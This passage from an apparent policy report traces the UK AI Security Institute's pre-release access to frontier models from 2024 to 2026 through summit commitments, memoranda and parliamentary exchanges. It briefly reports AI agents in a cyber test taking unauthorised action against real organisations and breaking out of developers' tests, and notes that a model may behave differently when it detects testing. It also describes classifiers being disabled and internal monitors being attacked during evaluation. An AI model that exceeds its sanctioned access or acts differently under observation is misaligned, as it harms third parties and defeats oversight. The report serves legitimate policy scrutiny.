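Clegg could reply that the American institute could just as well share its results with the British one. The Bletchley statement supports him, since it points to testing in a model's home country and sharing the results. But Britain can only receive results if the American institute tests the model. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the institute's access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as the first of their kind. Meta was not a party to either. TIME also reported that the British institute had around ten times the American one's budget. Meta may have shown Llama 3 to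 American officials informally, but the available accounts of Clegg's remarks do not mention this. Without an American test, his argument would leave the model unexamined by any government.

The o1 results also suggest that a second tester can add useful information. The American institute used public hacking challenges, on which o1 came first. The British institute used mainly private tasks, which developers are less likely to have included in a model's training data, and o1 came slightly behind Sonnet on those. Either set alone would have given a less balanced picture. OpenAI had to deal with two teams, which is still far fewer than if every country ran its own tests.

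The Bletchley statement also supports the fourth step. However, it leaves governments free to protect their citizens from models used in their territory, and Llama 3 could affect people in Britain as easily as people in California.

A strict home-country rule would also leave Britain with very little to test. City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’* reports that Clegg, after leaving Meta, said no one trains large language models in the UK. He was talking about industrial policy and may have been exaggerating. But if he was right, the institute would have no British models to examine and would depend on other governments for information about foreign ones.

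Clegg may also have thought the tests less urgent than British ministers did. Fortune (2023) reported that he had described public fears about AI as a "moral panic" on the eve of the Bletchley summit. Someone who thinks a risk is exaggerated will object sooner to the burden of checking for it. His argument is still a good one against repeating the same test for dozens of governments, but it is a weak reason to refuse one test by a government that had the staff to run it and an agreement to share what it found.

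### Llama 3 and published weights

The argument for relying on tests after release is weakest for a model like Llama 3, because Meta publishes the weights and cannot recall or repair the copies that people download. A test after release comes too late to prevent harm from those copies. A country where such a model will be used can influence what becomes available only before release.

Publishing the weights also removes one of the developers' main reasons for caution, the fear of theft. Meta planned to publish Llama 3's weights anyway, so it would mainly have lost some secrecy before the launch if the institute had leaked them. Clifford's principle that governments should have a model in its public form implies that the institute should have received the weights.

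In Meta's favour, publishing a model gives the institute deeper access than it usually gets to a closed model, and the institute doesn't need Meta's permission. But this access comes only after release, when Meta can no longer act on the results for that version.

An open model is sometimes no more capable than closed models already on sale, so its developer could also argue that publishing it adds little danger. In 2026, UK AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the institute has already tested a closed model of similar ability, it will have some idea of what to expect. But the closed model's developer can still monitor its users and tighten its safeguards, which Meta can't do for a downloaded copy. The claim that an open model adds little danger also needs checking before release,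 which the institute wanted to do.

### Meta and the institute after April 2024

The institute's first published results, in May 2024, identify the five models only by colour, so they do not show whether any of them was Llama 3 or another Meta model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was unknown whether the institute had access to the developers' latest versions.

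Officials gave a fuller account in November. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the 16 included an OpenAI model and that the institute named "the likes of" OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as having come forward. The institute did not name Meta, and said it wanted to work with more companies. In January 2025, TIME identified three models tested before launch, which came from the same three developers. Neither list was complete, so the institute may also have tested a Llama model without either it or Meta announcing the test.

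## Written agreements on access, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2024 the institute had tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reportedly from Google DeepMind. Governments and developers had also begun to put their intentions in writing, mostly in memoranda of understanding, which normally cannot be enforced in court. The published texts, like the Bletchley statement, contain no commitment by a named developer to give the British institute its models before release. The closest thing to one is a passage in OpenAI's announcement of a new product.

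### The agreement between London and Washington

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. No developer was a party to it. Donelan told MPs that the memorandum would help the two countries' institutes follow through on the commitments made at Bletchley (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

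The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), published the day after the signing, is a summary of the memorandum. According to the summary, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model". That test needed no early access, but by December the institutes had jointly tested two models before release, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

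It is less clear whether one institute may pass an unreleased model to the other. In its list of publications, AISI describes the memorandum as an agreement to "share model access". The government's summary mentions only sharing information, and only in accordance with national laws "and contracts". A developer that lends a model to one government can require by contract that no one else see it. The summary is more careful and probably the better guide. Anthropic's account of the June 2024 test fits the summary, since the British institute shared its results and Anthropic did not mention it sharing the model.

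The summary sets out no consequences if either government does less than it intended. Both governments have since changed, but the partnership survived. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, a later and much broader technology agreement with Britain, includes plans for more joint work on standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models and further exchanges of staff. The plans cover the institutes' work together and do not specify what developers must give them.

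### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These included all nine companies from the Bletchley testing session and a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai. Others joined later, according to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

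The companies undertook to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them. In doing so, they "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The text gives independent testers and the companies' "home governments" as examples of external evaluators.

This sentence requires a company to consider the results of outside tests, but does not require it to supply a model for testing. If no outsider has tested the model, there are no external results to consider. Even where results exist, "as appropriate" lets the company judge whether they matter. The phrase appears four times in the commitments, including in the passage on sharing confidential details with governments.

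There was a practical case for flexible wording. The 16 organisations ranged from OpenAI to Samsung, and the British institute had only just passed 30 technical staff. It could not have tested every model they released, and few other bodies could have tested the rest. But the drafters could have made a firmer promise covering only the most capable models, or a fixed number each year.

The definition of "home government" weakened Britain's position more. It means the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, and none of the 16 companies had theirs in Britain. The Bletchley wording referred to the country that develops a model, so ministers could at least have claimed Google DeepMind's models as British, but the signatory at Seoul was Google, a Californian company. The British institute could still count as an independent tester, or as one of the "other bodies" that a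 company's home government deems appropriate, though in that case the US government would decide.

The text includes no penalty for breaking the promises in it. Companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and to explain any change of approach in public. Their firmest promise was not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

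For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the science department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given that three developers had reportedly not provided access before release. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". This did not answer the question, because the companies had not agreed in Seoul to provide that access.

### The American agreements and OpenAI's British one

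The American institute obtained clearer wording. On 29 August 2024 its parent agency, NIST, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". None of the later British memoranda contains such a phrase.

The American wording has limits too. A developer could argue about which new models are "major", and a framework for receiving models is not quite a promise to deliver each one by a certain date. NIST described the memoranda without reproducing them, and TechRepublic reported that they were not legally binding. Britain was not a party, but NIST wrote that the American institute would give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British partner.

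Two weeks later, on 12 September, OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview and announced that it had "recently formalized agreements" with the American and British institutes. It had begun to carry them out by giving both institutes early access to a research version of the model. OpenAI called this a first step towards a process for testing future models "prior to and following their public release", the same words NIST had used.

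This is the best public evidence that Britain has a written agreement with a developer about early access. The repeated phrase suggests that the British terms resembled the American ones, although OpenAI may have used the wording of one agreement to describe both. Neither side appears to have published the text or the date of the British agreement. OpenAI had a motive to advertise its cooperation after the bad publicity of the spring, but it could hardly have invented an agreement that the government was free to deny. The claim is also more credible because both institutes tested o1 in the following months, during what NIST called "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

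Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have similar agreements. Matt Clifford told MPs in November 2023 that officials were negotiating access terms with both companies and OpenAI, and it would be odd if only OpenAI had reached an agreement. But neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has announced such an agreement with Britain as plainly as OpenAI has.

### Three British memoranda

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed a memorandum with each of the three developers and published all three in full. Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February, the day before Kyle announced the institute's new name. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed on 21 July. Demis Hassabis and Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed the *Memorandum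 of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which DSIT published on 11 December.

As the titles suggest, the memoranda are mainly about using AI in Britain and attracting investment in it. Testing takes up very little space.

| Memorandum | Access to models for the institute | Research and information | Public services, infrastructure and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
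| Anthropic, February 2025 | No clause | Continued research with the institute on capabilities and security risks; Anthropic's data on how people use AI | AI tools for government services; supply chains for advanced AI; support for start-ups and universities |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | No clause | Possible new programme for sharing technical information; possible work on safety and safeguards | AI in government and small businesses; possible investment in AI Growth Zones |
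| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | More exchange of technical information; joint research on safety, security and resilience | Gemini for government departments and schools; automated laboratories |

The memorandum with Anthropic has no access clause, and its only sentence about the institute concerns research. Anthropic presented the deal in its announcement as a way to improve public services. The lack of an access clause does not mean that Anthropic had decided against early access, which it had already given twice in 2024. But without such a clause, Anthropic did not breach its only public agreement with Britain when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without supplying the model to the institute.

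The OpenAI memorandum is even more tentative. Under it, cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's "existing partnership" with the institute. This is presumably the arrangement OpenAI had announced the previous September, but the memorandum does not describe that arrangement or specify whether it covers models before release.

Only Google DeepMind undertook to give the institute access to models. Sunak had announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, but the 2025 memorandum kept only the word "priority". The same document gives British scientists "priority access" to Google's research tools, such as AlphaGenome. There the phrase more naturally means preference over other users than access before a tool's release. If it has the same meaning in the clause on the institute, Google could comply by giving the institute's staff generous access on launch day.

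Careless drafting is unlikely to explain this. Google had faced public criticism less than four months earlier over its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both sides knew how much the word "early" mattered. In Google's favour, "technical access" suggests deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. The company had also given the institute early access to Gemini 3 only weeks before the memorandum came out, which was more than its written promise required.

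Google DeepMind also signed a separate research memorandum with the institute. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), posted on the day of the announcement, says the memorandum covered joint publications and shared access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas". The research was to cover ways of monitoring a model's reasoning, and AI's effects on people's wellbeing and the economy. The post describes this as broadening a partnership that had consisted of testing since November 2023, so the testing must rest on an earlier arrangement, which the post does not describe. It also says the institute had tested Google's "most capable models" since then. This is compatible with the late handover of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the post does not specify testing before release.

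All three DSIT memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and none provides a penalty or a complaints procedure. Only the Google DeepMind memorandum has a fixed term, 36 months, so it should run until about the end of 2028. Under its terms, taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competing for government contracts. This sensibly protects fair tendering, but it means the department cannot use its spending power to encourage compliance.

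Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to any binding agreements. Some probably exist, since a developer would want enforceable promises of confidentiality before handing over an unreleased model. But a confidentiality agreement would not necessarily require the developer to submit models for testing.

### Access to the models of 2026

The institute's reports give a better idea of the access it receives than the memoranda do. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". In November it published tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, meaning a version saved before the final one. By 2026 it was regularly publishing results on named models. Some of those reports needed no agreement because they covered models whose weights anyone could download.

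Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not state when the institute received the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says the institute had "early access". This is true in at least one sense, since the institute published its findings when the model was not publicly available. The Decoder reported that only about 50 companies could use it.

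The institute probably also had Mythos Preview before the announcement, because it published its findings only six days afterwards. In 2024 it needed one to two weeks to run and write up even its lightest tests. The Mythos tests were much heavier and included ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The institute may have become faster since 2024, but six days would still have been very little time.

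No one could run tests of that size by typing into a chat window, so the testers must have used their access to connect the model to their own software. They gave the model access to a simulated network and instructed it to attack.

The institute did not state in the Mythos Preview report whether any safeguards were off. That August, it published a report on an incident in which agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In that report, it explained that developers normally deploy their models with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour, and that it can disable them as "a trusted testing partner". The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop quoted the institute as saying that running tests with the developers' cyber classifiers off was "standard". If this was already the practice in April, the institute probably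 tested Mythos Preview without its cyber classifiers.

This access goes further than what Google gave its outside testers for Gemini Ultra, although a model without its classifiers is still not a helpful-only model. AISI later named Mythos 5 as a model involved in the incident, so by the summer of 2026 AISI had been able to test the direct predecessor of the model Anthropic withheld in September.

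The evidence of access before release is more direct for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said it had tested Astra before release. AISI published one evaluation of the model on 28 September. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that this evaluation was run entirely in simulation, on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

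Astra shows how much access a willing developer could give, but the arrangement came under strain in the same month. On 25 September, Kelly described newspaper reports that the institute would not receive the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to hold new models back until the American government had tested them. This would have been Anthropic's second such case within a month, after Mythos 5.1.

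The reports came from unnamed sources, and the companies had not confirmed them. The British AI minister's statement in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models suggests that any exclusion was short or incomplete. If the reports were right, though, a company willing to share a model with the British institute could still withhold it because its own government had asked it to. The British memoranda do not cover that situation, even though the wording agreed at Bletchley and Seoul had already given a developer's home country the stronger claim to its models.

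The institute's own difficulties also limited what it could do with a model that autumn. AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the August report. It had since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and could resume most of its work. For several weeks, then, it could not have run its most dangerous tests on any new model. A developer might also hesitate to remove safeguards for a tester that had just lost control of an experiment, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is reported to have given this as a reason for withholding a model.

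### How much the agreements changed

Access was more regular in 2025 and 2026 than in early 2024, but the published memoranda cannot explain most of the improvement. Anthropic supplied two models in 2024, before it had signed any publicly known agreement with Britain, and Google DeepMind provided early access to Gemini 3 shortly before its memorandum was published. In September 2026, 19 months after signing its memorandum, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

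OpenAI's 2024 agreement more plausibly made a difference. The institute apparently did not get GPT-4o early, but it received both versions of o1 once the agreement was in place. The agreement may have caused the change, or it may have recorded a decision that OpenAI had already made. Either way, written terms would have settled some of the practical matters that had been obstacles in 2023, such as who could see the model and whether OpenAI could log the institute's questions, so staff would not have had to renegotiate them for each new model.

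Access has also deepened. In 2023 officials were content with models in the form the public would get. By 2026 they could routinely switch off a developer's cyber filters. In July 2026 AISI also published lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, the systems that watch what models do inside the company. The public memoranda do not provide for either kind of access. Unpublished contracts may, or the developers may have come to trust the testers.

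AISI has added partner companies slowly. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, covering evaluations of high-risk capabilities and tests of safeguards. Its list of posts up to late October includes no comparable announcement for Meta or xAI, both of which attended the Bletchley testing session. They may still have given the institute some access, because it does not announce every test.

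Publication has improved the most. In 2024 the institute identified the models in its first published results only by colour. By 2026 it was naming models and sometimes reporting within days of their announcement. No published memorandum requires this for safety tests, although Google DeepMind's research agreement provides for joint publications. The institute still seldom reports when it received a model, how long it had access or what the developer changed as a result. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about what a model did in a test, but not whether the test came early enough to be useful.

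Each developer still decides whether to give the institute access to each model. Ministers have not published the agreements that would show what each developer has committed to, and in January 2026 a minister declined to tell Parliament which models the institute had received. The public therefore cannot tell whether a developer has broken its agreement.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

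In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

An "embedded" evaluator works within the company and can see roughly what its employees see. The case for this arrangement is also a criticism of the testing Britain had sought since 2023. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually received a finished model shortly before release, too late to catch some dangers. Companies use new models internally, often long before release, and a model that behaves badly could do damage there. Many risks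 also depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester cannot learn from the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. But other organisations had already made similar arguments, and the point about internal use is hard to rebut. Even six weeks of testing before launch would come too late to prevent harm that a model had done inside the company three months earlier. The proposal's weakness is that an evaluator who works in a company's offices, with its permission and alongside its staff, may find it harder to criticise the company.

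Neither company is reported to have offered the British institute a role. The institute has relevant experience because it has already tested companies' internal monitors. On 12 October it published its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, with a plan to work with industry on them. It could also contribute classified knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks that private evaluators lack. But an American company might hesitate to give a foreign government's officials free access to its systems, and the US government might object if the September reports about the White House were accurate.

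An evaluator admitted under the arrangement would have an employee's access and would not have to wait for the developer to decide to hand over each model, the step at which British access has most often failed. Claude 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1 all reached customers before the institute had them because their developers did not hand them over in time. A company could still withdraw the evaluator's invitation.

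## Parliament's questions and the promised law

In May 2024, a committee of MPs asked ministers which models the institute had received, and when. A full answer could have settled most of the argument over the previous month's press reports, but ministers have never given one. The government has also not introduced the law that Labour promised in 2024 for the companies building the most powerful models.

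### The Committee's questions

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024. The committee wrote that the institute's reported difficulties in getting access to unreleased models were, "if accurate, a major concern". It warned that developers would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to win public trust in AI if they released new models "without the promised independent assessment".

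The Committee did not establish whether the reports were accurate. Its evidence was Politico's story and the fact that Michelle Donelan had not told the Commons on 17 April which models the institute would test before release. It also accepted a strong version of the Bletchley promise, listing an agreement by nine developers to work with governments on testing before deployment "for the most extreme risks" among the summit's results. A footnote cites the published testing statement, but the wording closely follows Matt Clifford's firmer evidence to the same Committee. A few pages later the Committee wrote more cautiously of "the reported agreement".

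It asked the government to publish:

- which models the institute had tested before deployment, the nature of the tests and a summary of the findings
- whether the developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change the institute asked for
- which models the institute had been unable to get, and why
- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification

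The request for reasons was especially useful because press reports had not separated the possible explanations. The institute might lack access to a model because the developer had refused, because the two sides were still negotiating, or because the model was finished too late to test. Only a refusal would clearly break a promise.

### The reply of January 2025

Sunak called a general election the day before the Committee approved its report, so the Labour government elected in July wrote the reply. The Committee published the reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after its own report, under the same title, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

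Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, says the government addressed all 62 of the Committee's recommendations. On access to models, the government replied that the institute was working with several developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. Neither Whittaker's summary nor one by another law firm, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, names a model or mentions a refusal or a developer that had declined to make a change.

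Without naming a model or revealing a commercial secret, the government could have said that no developer had refused. It apparently did not, but this is only weak evidence of a refusal, because officials may have avoided the whole subject. Wiggin also reports that work was continuing to secure access agreements for testing before and after deployment, so some of the negotiations Clifford described in November 2023 were probably still unfinished 14 months later.

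Commercial sensitivity was a poor reason not to discuss the models in Politico's story. By January 2025, Claude 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3 had been public for at least seven months. The institute had also published its tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so it could evidently name a model after its release.

### Sixteen models

In November 2024, between the Committee's report and the government's reply, the institute published *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung. *Our First Year* says that the institute had evaluated 16 models, but not how many of them it had tested before release.

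Other sources give only a partial breakdown. The five anonymous models in the institute's first published results were all public when it tested them. The known pre-release tests from that period covered Gemini Ultra (reported by the press but not officially confirmed), the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview. Together, these account for at most nine models. The institute may have tested the others before release, after they went on sale, or both.

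Even an exact split would not answer the Committee, because a count of tests leaves out the models that the institute requested but did not get. Ten tests before release would be an excellent record in a year with ten important launches but a mediocre one in a year with 30. All ten tests could also have been of models from one or two cooperative companies.

Ministers continued to give totals like this. In October 2025, when an MP asked about making testing before release compulsory, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models, "both pre and post deployment", according to Parallel Parliament. The total had roughly doubled in a year, but it doesn't show whether the institute was getting models earlier.

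### The "running commentary" answer

Google had announced that the institute had early access to Gemini 3. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had also received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested or on those it had been given access to. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities", as Parallel Parliament records, and added that the institute aimed to publish results where it could.

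Secrecy is easiest to defend before a launch, because a developer that feared leaks would be slower to hand over its models. Some findings are dangerous to publish even after launch. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak, or of the information a model can give about a pathogen, could help someone misuse the model.

The argument about cooperation is harder to judge. Developers take part voluntarily, so officials may fear that a company they publicly named for refusing would stop dealing with them. Naming could also be unfair to a company that had offered a model when the institute had no staff free to test it. But criticism has not obviously driven developers away. Anthropic gave the institute a model two months after Politico's story, and Google announced early access to Gemini 3 less than three months after the parliamentarians' open letter. Neither company withdrew, though both may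 have had other reasons to cooperate.

None of these arguments explains why ministers cannot say, after a model's launch, whether the institute had access to it beforehand. The January question was about models that were already public, so a yes or no for each of the four developers would have revealed no test results or launch plans.

Narayan has also been willing to discuss access when the news was good. In May 2026 he told the Commons that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, and he mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates. A company could have engaged with the institute without supplying a model. In August he told Reuters that Britain had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation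 Could Follow*. He is not reported to have named the exceptions. In October he announced that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

If ministers announce successes but decline to discuss failures, a developer that withholds a model looks no worse than one that supplies it, which removes one of the few incentives to take part in a voluntary scheme. MPs also cannot easily judge the policy. In the same Commons exchange in May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's "pre-release analysis" had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Neither xAI nor the institute is known to have announced a pre-release test of Grok, and Narayan's reply did not say whether there had been one.

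Without a public record of access, outsiders have to rely on what companies and ministers say. The government could reduce this problem with little downside by publishing, some months after each launch, when the institute received the model and what form of access it had. It could still keep the findings confidential and answer the Committee's more sensitive questions in private.

### From a promised bill to a possible one

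A legal duty to submit models would make secrecy about access less important, since a regulator could enforce the duty whether or not the public knew the details. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Wiggin reports that the government, in its January 2025 reply to the Committee, promised to consult "shortly" on "highly targeted" legislation to do this. Whittaker expected the consultation that spring, based on the government's response to a separate plan for AI.

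The same legislation would put the institute on a statutory footing, so that it existed under an Act of Parliament and not merely as part of a department. This would make it harder for a minister to close the institute or change its purpose, but would not by itself oblige anyone to give it a model. The government said the change would strengthen the institute's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. Ilott and Leung had been more hopeful in November 2024, calling the plan a critical step towards giving the institute the "power and independence" it needed. They expected it to give developers long-term clarity about how to work with the institute. Hersey reported that the promised law would make it easier for the institute to work with more companies. Companies outside the original three might well take a statutory body more seriously.

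There is no sign that the government published the consultation that spring or later, and ministers' language gradually weakened. On 30 June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make testing before deployment compulsory. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to deliver its manifesto commitment, according to Parallel Parliament, but she gave no date and did not say whether the law would cover testing. Narayan did not mention legislation when he answered the similar question that October. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked him in May 2026, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", he talked about progress on the government's plan for AI and growth. By August he was telling Reuters that binding rules were possible if the voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

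None of these replies explained the delay. Narayan offered a general defence in May, saying that Britain regulates AI "at the point of use", through the bodies that already oversee fields such as broadcasting and data protection. This approach has merit because a regulator that knows a field can judge how an AI product affects it, but it cannot help with testing before release, when there are no uses to regulate.

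The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Andy Burnham had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under Burnham either. It also reported frustration in the House of Lords that the "comprehensive AI legislation" promised under Starmer had not appeared. The government's January 2025 proposal was narrower and should have been quicker to draft.

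### Parliament's demands in late 2026

MPs returned to the subject after AI agents broke out of their developers' tests and into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether he was considering statutory requirements. She also objected that Clifford, who had described the access negotiations to her Committee's predecessors, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

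Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee pointed out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) of the law firm Brabners describe the proposed regulator as able to do both. They add that one body might not know enough about every industry, and that developers keep updating AI products after launch.

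Some existing regulators were less convinced that they needed new laws. The Information Commissioner's Office told the Joint Committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the head of the equality regulator said the greatest obstacle was money. But these bodies deal with discrimination and misuse of data after a system is in use. They also acknowledged that they could not approve or refuse new AI products in advance, so their evidence does little to weaken the case for a power to test unreleased models.

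Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee, also introduced a private member's bill that September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would ban "superintelligent" systems that could seriously damage national security by subverting or displacing human authorities. It would also monitor and restrict the resources that could be used to build such systems. The bill lacked government support, without which private members' bills rarely pass.

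On 12 October Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Specifically, he proposed amending a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She was right about testing, because incident reporting, though useful, happens after the harm or near miss.

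The next day another Commons committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). On 18 November it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the plan, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

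The power to prohibit matters because most of the developers are American. A British law could not easily force a company in San Francisco to hand over a model, but it could bar the company from offering the model in Britain until the institute had tested it. Parliament would still have to decide which models the law covered, how long the tests could take, and whether an "experimental" launch like Gemini 2.5 Pro's counted as deployment. If the White House asked a company not to share a model abroad, the company might launch it everywhere except Britain. That would protect British users from an untested product, but they would also go without it, and people elsewhere could still misuse the model against them.

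Burnham put a different plan to senior MPs on 30 November. His four proposed safeguards included letting independent experts assess how well companies manage risks, and he offered the institute's help in evaluating models. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. But IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* mentions no British bill. Burnham wanted world leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027. Even if they do, Parliament would have to pass a law before anyone in Britain could require a developer to submit a model.
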